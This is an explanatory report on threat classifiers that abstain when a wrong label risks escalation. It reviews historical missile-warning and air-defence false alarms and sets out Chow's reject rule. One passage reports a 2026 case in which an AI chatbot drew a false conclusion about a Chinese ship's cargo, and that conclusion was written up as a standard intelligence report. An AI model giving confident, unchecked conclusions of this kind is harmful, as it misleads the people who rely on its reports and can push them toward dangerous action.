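# Designing automated threat classifiers to abstain when false alarms risk escalation

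## What a threat classifier does and what it means to abstain

Armed forces that watch for missiles and aircraft receive more signals than people can examine one at a time, so software sorts them first. A threat classifier is software that labels a sensed object or event as a threat, as harmless, or as one of several types. Some classifiers follow handwritten if-then rules, and Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that nuclear operations have relied on this kind of automation for decades. Newer classifiers learn from examples. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect the US military to bring AI into missile warning mainly to combine data from different sensors, partly to reduce false alarms. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, says human judgement will remain final in any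 decision to use them.

An ordinary classifier gives a label for every input. An abstaining classifier has one more output, which means "cannot tell". The case for adding it rests on what a wrong label can do. A state that sends its bombers into the air after a false alarm may look to its rival like a state about to attack, and the rival may respond in kind. This is inadvertent escalation: a step toward wider war that a state takes because it misreads what is happening. (Horowitz and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a deliberate act that crosses an adversary's red line without the actor knowing it.)

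So there are two things to settle. When should the machine withhold a label, and what happens next if it does?

### From sensor to decision

The US missile-warning system is a well-documented example, in part because two senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated its false alarms in 1980. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the chain at the time. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 STRATCOM instruction that shows much the same design, though it may since have been replaced.

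Suppose an intercontinental missile leaves its silo in Russia. Infrared satellites detect the heat of the burning motor, and the system compares its infrared signature with those of earlier launches. This step, called detection, separates a real event from background such as aurora or solar glare. Other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, and Hart and Goldwater call the balance between missing a launch and overloading the system with irrelevant reports a continuing problem.

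The next step is tracking, in which successive measurements give the missile's path and computers work out where it could land. Ground radars then detect the object itself in flight. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian warning command, does most of the sensor fusion, which combines the satellite and radar reports into one judgement. Classification proper begins only after that. The 2011 instruction calls it discrimination, meaning the sorting of events that threaten the United States or its allies from those that do not.

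A system can detect a missile correctly and still be unable to tell whether it is a threat. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-type missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. The sensors detected them correctly, but the "fan" of one track, the area the missile might reach, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a White House memorandum written the next day. For a while, the people assessing the track knew what the object was but could not rule out that it was headed for North America.

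Officers, not software, make the assessment, and in 1980 they did it through three levels of conference call:

- A missile display conference brought together the duty officers at the command posts to look at anything the sensors had picked up.
- A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to help forces survive an attack.
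- A missile attack conference brought in all senior personnel, including the president.

Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to the end of June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. There were also four threat assessment conferences in that period, none involving an attack. The Kuril launch prompted one, and a decaying rocket body, simulated data and a faulty chip prompted the others. No missile attack conference had ever met. The 2011 instruction uses the names "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, and no comparable recent counts are public.

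The last link is action, which has to happen quickly. The timeline below comes from *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) by Blair, a former US missile launch officer. It assumes a Russian attack with land-based missiles.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in a threat: no, medium or high |
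| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of STRATCOM briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The order goes out and crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
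| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads begin to explode |

Decision time is the interval between a warning and the last moment leaders could respond before impact. Here it runs from minute 4 to about minute 17, and the president has seven or eight minutes of it. The first confidence report comes at least six minutes before radar can provide any data, so a classifier that waited for radar before giving any label would use up about half of the decision time or more.

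That gap matters because the United States relies on dual phenomenology, the requirement that two sensors measuring different physical effects confirm an attack. For example, one sensor could be a satellite that detects heat and the other a radar that detects solid objects. Sunlight on cloud might cause a false alarm in the satellite but should not affect the radar. The protection fails if one fault affects both reports, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For instance, a corrupted computer that receives both reports could pass on a false count of missiles.

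Launch on warning and launch under attack differ in how much confirmation they require. Under launch on warning, leaders may fire on evidence from one family of sensors, for instance at minute 9 on infrared data alone. Under launch under attack, they need evidence from two families but still fire before impact, for instance at minute 15, once the radars agree. The terms are not always used this way. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified US records, the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two identically during the Cold War. Strategic Air Command, which then controlled US bombers and land-based missiles, used "launch under attack" only when commanders had waited for confirmation. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* argues that "launch on warning" better describes present US policy. The Jamestown Foundation describes China as also developing an early-warning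 counterstrike posture, with the same exposure to false signals.

### How air defence differs

Air defence on land or at sea uses the same steps but allows less time. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and comes over a ship's radar horizon 27 kilometres away arrives in ninety seconds. Events are also far more frequent, because airliners, friendly aircraft and hostile ones can share the same sky, and in wartime real attacks may come every day. A crew can therefore learn from experience what an attack looks like, whereas nobody on the strategic side has ever seen one.

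Errors in air defense also have different consequences from errors in strategic warning. A battery that wrongly holds fire may be destroyed, or lose the ship or town it protects, and one that wrongly fires may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. US Patriot batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 with human operators in the loop (Messmer, 2025, *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*). Such errors are lethal, but they are not usually passed up to the national leadership, whereas an error in strategic warning goes directly to it.

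US doctrine sets different standards for strategic and regional missile warning. Hayes quotes the 2011 instruction as requiring strategic warning to be "unambiguous", while regional commanders follow a policy of "assured" warning, which prioritizes speed and accepts more false reports. In peacetime, an operator in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a missile report. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce that to one, which can remove a safeguard against accidental reports when they would do the most harm. The same abstention rate is unlikely to suit both strategic and regional warning, even though the two rely on the same satellites and ground stations.

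### Right and wrong labels

A yes/no label has four possible outcomes. If an attack is under way, "threat" is correct and "no threat" is a miss. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the US coast would probably be missed, because no sensor would pick them up. If there is no attack, "no threat" is correct and "threat" is a false alarm, as when sunlight reflected from clouds is labelled a missile.

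The probability that a "threat" label is correct depends heavily on the base rate, the fraction of events that are real attacks. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 99% of attacks and mislabel only one harmless event in a thousand. If one event in a million is an attack, then over a million events it will give about one correct "threat" label and about a thousand false ones, so almost all of its alarms will be wrong despite its low error rate.

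A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If it attaches 90% confidence to a hundred labels, about ninety should be correct. Engineers can check this for missile launches, which are common, but not for nuclear attacks. Messmer makes the related point that little data from nuclear crises exists, so a system trained on other crises may misread the signals in a nuclear one.

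Evaluating a classifier that can abstain requires two further measures. Coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and selective risk is the error rate among those inputs. A classifier that sees 1,000 events, labels 950 of them and gets 19 of those wrong has a coverage of 95% and a selective risk of 2%. Neither figure means much without the other, because a classifier can lower its selective risk by abstaining on every difficult input.

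Some inputs are difficult because they are new. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that was absent from the data used to train and calibrate the classifier. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, put the idea formally. Let X be the measured features and Y the correct label. Data are out of distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) in use differs from the one in training, and this can happen in two ways:

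- In a covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the relation between features and label, stays the same. Their example is a dog in a raincoat. A familiar missile seen through unfamiliar weather would be another.
- In a semantic shift, P(Y|X) itself changes, typically because a new class has appeared. Their example is a fox shown to a classifier that knows only dogs and cats.

The dog in the raincoat still has a correct label, which a better classifier might find, but the fox has none on the list, so the classifier can avoid an error only by abstaining. Missile warning ran into the same problem in 1960, when a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, an incident the National Security Archive counts among the first false warnings. A classifier whose only types were missiles, aircraft and satellites would have had no correct label for those echoes.

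Other inputs are difficult because an adversary has spoofed them, which means creating or altering a signal to produce a wrong label or force an abstention. An example is the echo from a cheap drone fitted with reflectors to resemble a bomber. Horowitz and colleagues warn that false data can cause deep neural networks to assign wrong labels with high confidence. A rule to abstain when confidence is low gives no protection against such errors.

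### What abstention is not

Abstention is easy to confuse with "no threat", a weak alarm or a sensor outage. Each calls for a different response, so a display or message format that merges any of them with abstention hides information the officers need.

A result of "no threat" means the classifier has examined the event and found it harmless, so officers can turn to something else. An abstention leaves the event unresolved, and showing it on screen as a blank or a count of zero would give one message two meanings, as NORAD's system did in 1980. To test its lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The message meant both that the line was working and that no missiles were coming. When a failed chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, the test message became an attack report. NORAD afterwards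 switched to a message that gave only the state of the communications.

A weak alarm is harder to distinguish from abstention, since many classifiers abstain when their confidence is low. The difference is whether the confidence figure is reliable. Suppose an infrared signature falls between two known missile types, and 30% of hundreds of similar past cases turned out to be threats. A commander can reasonably act on a 30% alarm in this case. Now suppose the signature resembles nothing on file. A standard neural-network classifier will still divide 100% among the types it knows and may again report 30%, but it should abstain because no past cases support that figure.

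The reporting scale in Blair's timeline has no option to abstain. A warning team that cannot judge an event must choose between "no" confidence, which will look like an all-clear, and "medium", which triggers a call to the president. According to War on the Rocks, launching under attack also becomes an option at "medium or high confidence".

A sensor outage is a condition of the equipment, and the 2011 instruction handles it separately. It grades each type of sensor green when it can watch at least 75% of the area a threat might come from, yellow from 25% to below 75%, and red below 25%. In the regional system, crews must report at once any change in status that they expect to last more than two minutes, with the cause and the likely time of repair. Abstention concerns one event and can occur when every sensor is green. A fault may well cause an abstention if the classifier detects that its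 input is corrupt. But an outage with no event to judge is not an abstention, and a failed sensor that sends no data looks the same as a quiet sky unless someone reports its status.

The instruction also lists the errors a regional warning crew can make, including a false report and a "mission failure", which means that an operator did not release a report of an event that met the criteria. Under these rules, a crew that held back a doubtful report of a real launch would have failed, however good its reasons. Hayes finds the repeated demand for unambiguous information unrealistic because real-world information is normally degraded, and the demand also gives crews a reason to guess.

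### What follows an abstention

Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when a classifier abstains, whether that is waiting for the radar, asking another sensor, calling a conference or starting precautions. Otherwise, existing rules may settle it by accident. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. Under that rule, each abstention would have sent crews to their aircraft if "cannot tell" counted as an indication, and would have worked as an all-clear if it didn't. After the false alarms of that month, the command came closer to a real procedure for handling doubt by telling the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors first.

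In a memorandum that Time later quoted, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that nobody would do anything irretrievable on ambiguous computer information. That assurance does not rule out reversible steps, such as starting engines, which an adversary may be able to see. It also does not address the harm of waiting if the attack is real.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions. Records of past false alarms show what misled warning systems and how officers found out, but governments have released only some of them, and nobody can rerun an incident with a different classifier. Decision theory can give the exact conditions under which withholding a label is better than guessing, if someone supplies the probabilities and the harm each outcome would cause. Estimating that harm requires models of escalation, which trace how a rival might interpret an alert or a delay,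 but these are only as good as their assumptions about leaders. Statistical guarantees can limit a classifier's error rate, but usually only if new inputs resemble old ones. Experiments on classifiers test what happens when inputs are unfamiliar or faked, though researchers outside government must mostly use public data. Because an abstention leaves the decision to a person who has only a few minutes, experiments on people are also needed to show whether operators use an uncertain warning well, ignore it or treat it as an alarm.

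## Recorded false alarms and misidentifications

The fullest public count of ambiguous events in US missile warning is still the one Hart and Goldwater obtained for 1979 and the first half of 1980.

| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

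Routine conferences averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. The senators do not explain the increase. Each conference was called because a sensor had detected a physical event, or because someone had moved or reconfigured a sensor and expected odd readings. About one conference in 26 concerned a possible threat to North America. None led to a missile attack conference.

These counts suggest roughly how many abstentions the officers could have handled. Officers were already meeting about twice a week over possible threats, so a classifier that abstained only on those would have added little work. One that abstained on every event behind a conference would have called on them every two hours, day and night. Officers did hold that many conferences in 1980, but people get used to alarms. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote in November 1979 that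 false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them was disturbing. His memo is in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records.

The routine counts also leave out false reports that computers and communication links produced without any outside event. NORAD kept no record of these before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that they happened two or three times a year. Yet the two incidents that set the most aircraft moving in this period both began inside NORAD's own computers.

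### Test data: November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. The missiles were part of a simulated world war that engineers at Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado, had scheduled to test new warning software. According to *721st msg*, a U.S. Space Force page about a unit at the station, the engineers meant to run the hundreds of artificial launch messages on an off-line backup. The simulation somehow reached the live display.

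The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and at the Pentagon's command center. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that this made a local glitch seem unlikely. But one computer system fed all the screens, so their agreement came from a common-cause failure and was no evidence that the picture was real.

NORAD immediately alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, also took off, though neither the president nor the defense secretary was on board.

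Accounts differ on how seriously people took the warning. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the outset they had seen "a very high probability" that it was false. Robert Gates, a former White House staffer who later ran the CIA, gives a much more frightening version in his memoirs. In it, William Odom, a military assistant, wakes the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then rings back to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski plans to call the president, Odom rings a third time to say that the other warning systems show no launches. Odom's notes, now public, cast doubt on whether that call took place, and Brzezinski may have combined two alarms. The check against other warning systems is still plausible, because officers used it in June 1980.

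Nobody established exactly what went wrong. Press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of tests had not reproduced the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. The Air Force built a separate test facility afterwards.

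Abstaining on strange-looking inputs might not have prevented this false alarm, because the engineers had designed the simulation to resemble an attack. A classifier trained on simulated attacks, the only kind of nuclear attack data there is, might have labelled the input "threat" with high confidence because it would have closely resembled the training data. To abstain correctly, the classifier would have needed information about where the messages came from, such as a marker on all test data that causes the live system to reject it.

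The alarm also led to a diplomatic dispute. Five days later the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by press reports that top US leaders had not been told. The US replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable", and the Soviet government complained about the reply.

### Corrupted messages: May and June 1980

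The next alarms came from a device at NORAD that formatted warning data into messages for the other command posts. Defense Secretary Brown gave President Carter a minute-by-minute account in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

The first sign came on 28 May, when the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. A backup command post had a similarly brief false display. Officers recognised an anomaly at once and took no alert measures. NORAD began a technical investigation, but the device stayed in use.

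The alarm of 3 June, which began at about 2:26 in the morning in Washington, went on for half an hour.

| Minutes from first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | Its screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a display conference |
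| Soon after | The Pentagon's screen shows 220 land-based missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already; the duty officer calls a threat assessment conference |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers fit no pattern a real launch would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The lack of detections was reassuring only because officers could see that the sensors were working. Under some rules, a sensor that went dead counted as a sign of attack.

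NORAD's own screen never displayed the false data because it got its information by another route. This helped, since NORAD could tell callers that it saw no missiles, but it also meant that NORAD had no way of knowing what data its equipment was sending to everyone else.

People were quick to withhold judgement, but the aircraft moved anyway. Brown told Carter that Strategic Air Command takes these steps "even when the data is known to be ambiguous" so that the bombers can survive if the attack is real.

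According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such conferences normally included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and stayed up for several hours. In Washington, the president's emergency aircraft taxied into position but did not take off.

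NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault and did so on the afternoon of 6 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, and some of its crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, reports that the incident did not reach the level of a threat assessment conference and that the president's aircraft did not move.

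After the false alarm of 3 June, programmers modified the software to recognise a repeat of the error, but the change did not prevent another false alarm three days later, when the same component malfunctioned again. This is limited but useful evidence that a classifier that abstains only on faults its designers have already seen is likely to miss others.

Some later fixes were more general. NORAD added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from a message's contents and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the two numbers differ, the message was altered in transit. This check alone would not have caught the June 1980 fault, which arose while the device was composing the message, because a number calculated afterward would have matched the false contents. NORAD therefore also added programs to compare outgoing messages with incoming data, and a screen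 that shows its own staff what the other command posts are receiving.

False reports continued despite this. In 1985 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that its auditors were still seeing false events in the system, and that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically.

The senators also had the opposite worry, that controllers who had coped well with bad data when no attack was under way might not have coped with a real attack that came just after a burst of bad data. There had been "an air of confusion" even after everyone agreed that the numbers were false. An officer who has just spent half an hour learning to disbelieve the screen would have trouble recognizing a real attack, and so would a classifier that had begun abstaining on everything from a suspect channel.

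### A natural look-alike: September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and later reported four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds in a rare alignment with their orbits.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite data. He later said the computer had given the alarm its highest reliability rating. Petrov judged the alarm to be false because he expected a US first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, because he did not yet trust the new system, and because ground radars had found nothing after several minutes. No Soviet forces are publicly known to have moved.

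Petrov's reasoning relied only partly on the signal. The count of five missiles mattered because of what he believed about US strategy, which the infrared data could not show. The lack of radar confirmation was also weak evidence at that stage, because Soviet radars could not see over the horizon and would have detected nothing at first even in a real attack. Petrov could not directly confirm his judgement, which turned out to be right.

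Accounts differ on what Petrov did with the doubt. In some, Petrov told superiors that the alarm was false, and in others Petrov did not report it at all. Neither would be an abstention, because the first gives a "no threat" label that Petrov could not be sure of, and the second leaves the leadership unaware of the alarm. The software had no option to abstain, and it is hard to know how the Soviet leadership would have interpreted an abstention that month. Three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into their airspace, and relations with Washington were very bad.

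Engineers later corrected the error by comparing the data with those from a geostationary satellite, which stays over one point on the equator. Sunlight that reflects off a cloud towards one satellite is unlikely to reach another at a very different angle. This check is weaker than dual phenomenology because both satellites detect heat, but it addresses false alarms caused by reflected sunlight.

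Petrov received no reward, and his superiors reprimanded him for failing to record the incident in the duty log. He thought they withheld a reward because it would have drawn attention to the people responsible for the faulty system. Officers who saw this would not have concluded that reporting doubt helps a career.

### Real but harmless objects: January 1995 and spring 2003

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the aurora. It climbed to 1,453 kilometres. Operators at the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk saw an object that resembled a Trident missile from a US submarine in its speed and flight path. When the rocket's stages separated, it looked like a missile releasing several warheads.

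The sensor correctly detected a large rocket. The scientists had told thirty countries, including Russia, about the launch in advance. But the Russian foreign ministry did not pass the notice on to the military, which therefore lacked the information that would have identified the rocket.

Seeing only one rocket did not reassure anyone either, because Russian planners had considered an attack that began with a single missile, exploding high up to blind their radars before the main strike arrived. Petrov had treated a small number of missiles as evidence against an attack, but twelve years later a small number was consistent with one. A classifier that discounts small raids could therefore miss the start of a real attack.

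The warning reached President Yeltsin, who received the "nuclear briefcase" used to authorise a launch, and submarine commanders got orders to prepare for combat. Working out the trajectory took about eight of the ten minutes available to decide, according to Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst whose 1999 book *War Scare* is the source for much of the public detail. The track then showed that the rocket was flying away from Russia. It came down near Spitsbergen, as planned, 24 minutes after launch. Everyone involved waited for the track before judging whether the rocket was an attack, but by then the president and the forces were far more prepared for nuclear war than they had been a quarter of an hour earlier.

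The same kind of error occurred in air defence in 2003, with less time to decide and a worse outcome. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land.

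Two sources of information could have corrected the label. The first was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radar sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed, and the battery did not have the codes for one of the reply modes. A missing reply can mean an enemy, a missile or a friend with a broken radio, so it should have counted for very little. The second was the wider air picture from other units, which the battery could not receive because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

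The crew had about a minute. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. It also found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Later experiments studied this tendency, called automation bias, under more controlled conditions. On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

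In its 2005 review of Patriot, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that batteries had far more chances to observe friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Patriot engaged only a handful of Iraqi ballistic missiles, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were some 60 Patriot units, which made millions of observations of friendly aircraft possible. Over that many observations, even a very low misclassification rate was likely to kill someone. The board recommended more operator control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

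### Misread labels: the *Vincennes* in 1988 and a Chinese ship in 2026

In the remaining two cases, people or software misinterpreted data that nobody has shown to be faulty.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship shot it down seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board. According to the Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily along its assigned route and transmitting a civilian identification code.

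An operator in the ship's combat information centre, however, reported a military code of a type that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The most likely explanation is that the operator had left the identification equipment pointing at the airfield, so that it picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Crew members then called out that the aircraft they were tracking was descending towards the ship, when it was still climbing. Fogarty thought stress had led them to fit the data to the attack they expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

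The crew of the *Vincennes* had an "unknown" label available and used it, first tagging the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" because of where it had come from. They would therefore treat it as hostile unless further evidence showed it was harmless. The airliner never answered their radio warnings, perhaps because its pilots did not realise that the messages were for them, and the crew counted its silence against it. Captain Will Rogers held fire past the range at which the ship had planned to shoot, but he had less than four minutes in all between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding.

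The frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away and without the Aegis system, was watching the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat, but this did not stop the engagement.

The 2026 case involved a language model rather than a sensor classifier. The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a US intelligence report that circulated that spring, during the war with Iran, and identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and reached a conclusion about the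 cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the conclusion as a standard intelligence report.

US forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military aircraft already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and thought it had "almost started a war".

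The comparison between a chatbot and a threat classifier is limited. A chatbot has no fixed list of labels, so there is no natural place for an abstention, and an engineer cannot measure its coverage or selective risk without first deciding which questions to count. But any uncertainty in the chatbot's first answer was lost in the second step, because a report in the usual format looks like the work of an analyst who has checked it. A sensor classifier that abstains would have the same problem if software further along the chain turned its output into a standard message with no field for "cannot tell".

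The evidence for this case is thinner than for the others. It rests on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). There is no public investigation comparable to Fogarty's.

### Which bad inputs would have looked unfamiliar

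The incidents can be sorted by the kind of bad input that caused them. A designer will mainly want to know whether the input itself gave any sign that something was wrong.

| Bad input | Incidents | Did the input look odd? | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | November 1979 | No, its makers had imitated an attack | The origin of the data; silence from the sensors |
| Corrupted message | May and June 1980 | Yes, the counts jumped about and disagreed | Comparison with the sensors and between command posts |
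| Natural look-alike | September 1983 | Not to the software of the time | A different viewing angle; a second type of sensor |
| Real but harmless object | January 1995; the Tornado in 2003 | Only slightly, since the flight path fitted a known threat | More tracking time; a launch notice or an IFF reply |
| Misread label | *Vincennes*, 1988; Chinese ship, 2026 | No, the error arose in interpretation | A second reading of the original data |

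(The decaying rocket body of October 1979 and the Soviet training launch of March 1980 both belong with the real objects.)

Only the corrupted messages look easy to catch with a classifier that abstains on strange input. A simple consistency check would have been enough, since no real attack would appear as a jump from 2 missiles to 200 on one screen while the other screens stayed empty. The sunlight in 1983 might also have triggered an abstention if the software had tested for unusual viewing geometry. In the other cases, the input closely matched something the system already recognized, so a measure of unfamiliarity would probably have been low.

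The cases offer more support for cross-checks, because in most of them somebody held the correcting information at the time, though it did not always reach the person deciding. In both of NORAD's computer failures, data directly from the sensors contradicted the alarm. The captain of the *Sides* had judged flight 655 correctly, and the Norwegian notice was already in Moscow. An abstention would help if it prompted someone to look for such information and there was time to get it. Strategic Air Command could ring NORAD within moments, but the Patriot crew had a minute and no link to the wider air picture.

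### What these records leave out

Governments released most of this material late and in pieces. The public learned of the 28 May 1980 alarm about three decades later, when the National Security Archive obtained a heavily censored version of Brown's memo. Petrov's story came out in the 1990s. The number of similar incidents that remain secret, in these countries or in others with nuclear weapons, is unknown.

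The official accounts also conflict on basic facts. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) lists 6 June 1980 as a threat assessment conference, while the Senate report and the White House memo do not. The same GAO report first attributes the October 1979 alarm to the Mt. Hebo radar in Oregon and then, a page later, attributes the March 1980 alarm to that radar. After the November 1979 alarm, the State Department told NATO allies that the fighters had been launched because of an earlier alert, but there had been none. Investigators blamed the June alarms on a 46-cent chip, but Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, which leaves some doubt about the cause.

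People who studied the same incidents disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been at all close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980 and that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the error. GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, argues that the outcome depended partly on luck. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at that moment, or if there had been a serious political crisis, officers might have been jumpier and launched the bombers. The records are not enough to settle the disagreement, because it depends on what people would have done in circumstances that did not arise.

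There are too few cases for statistics. None of the 3,850 display conferences of 1979 and early 1980 involved an attack. If they were independent draws from a stable process, which they were not, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that any one of them was an attack would be about one in 1,300. That bound is far too loose for setting a threshold. The figures also don't measure how often a system would miss a real attack, since one that labelled every event harmless would have been right every time.

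Every false alarm in the strategic record ended without war, so the record contains no failure of the last safeguard and would make the checks look reliable even if they were not. Checks did fail in the *Vincennes* and Patriot cases, which occurred in air defence, where crews had less time and were already fighting. These cases show what people can do with an uncertain label under pressure, but nobody knows how well they apply to a command post that has ten minutes and has never seen an attack.

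## When withholding a label is the best decision

Too few past alarms are on record to set a threshold for abstaining, but decision theory can derive one from the probability that an attack is under way and the harm each wrong output would do. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Engineers call it a "reject" rule because the machine rejects an input it cannot label reliably. The rule remains the standard benchmark, and *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that a newer method, which compares probability densities, can reproduce it exactly.

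### Chow's rule

Let p be the probability that an event is an attack, given the sensor data. Let F be the loss from a false alarm, M the loss from a miss and A the loss from an abstention, and let a correct label have zero loss.

| Output | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| "Threat" | (1 − p)F |
| "No threat" | pM |
| Abstain | A |

The classifier should choose the output with the lowest expected loss. If p is the probability of a threat, and F, M and A are the losses from a false alarm, a miss and an abstention, then "threat" is better than abstaining when (1 − p)F < A, or p > 1 − A/F. "No threat" is better than abstaining when pM < A, or p < A/M. The classifier should abstain when p is between A/M and 1 − A/F. Chow gave all errors the same loss, and Hu (2011) sets out the version with unequal losses in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*

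The middle band exists only if A/M is smaller than 1 − A/F, which rearranges to A < FM/(F + M). If A is larger than that, one of the two labels always has a lower expected loss than abstaining, no matter how uncertain the event is.

Only the ratios between the costs matter, so the cost of abstaining, A, can be set at 1. Suppose, for illustration, that F and M are both 1,000, so a designer would accept 1,000 abstentions to avoid one false alarm or one miss. The classifier should then label an event "threat" if p is above 0.999, label it "no threat" if p is below 0.001, and abstain in between. This band would disappear only if A rose to 500.

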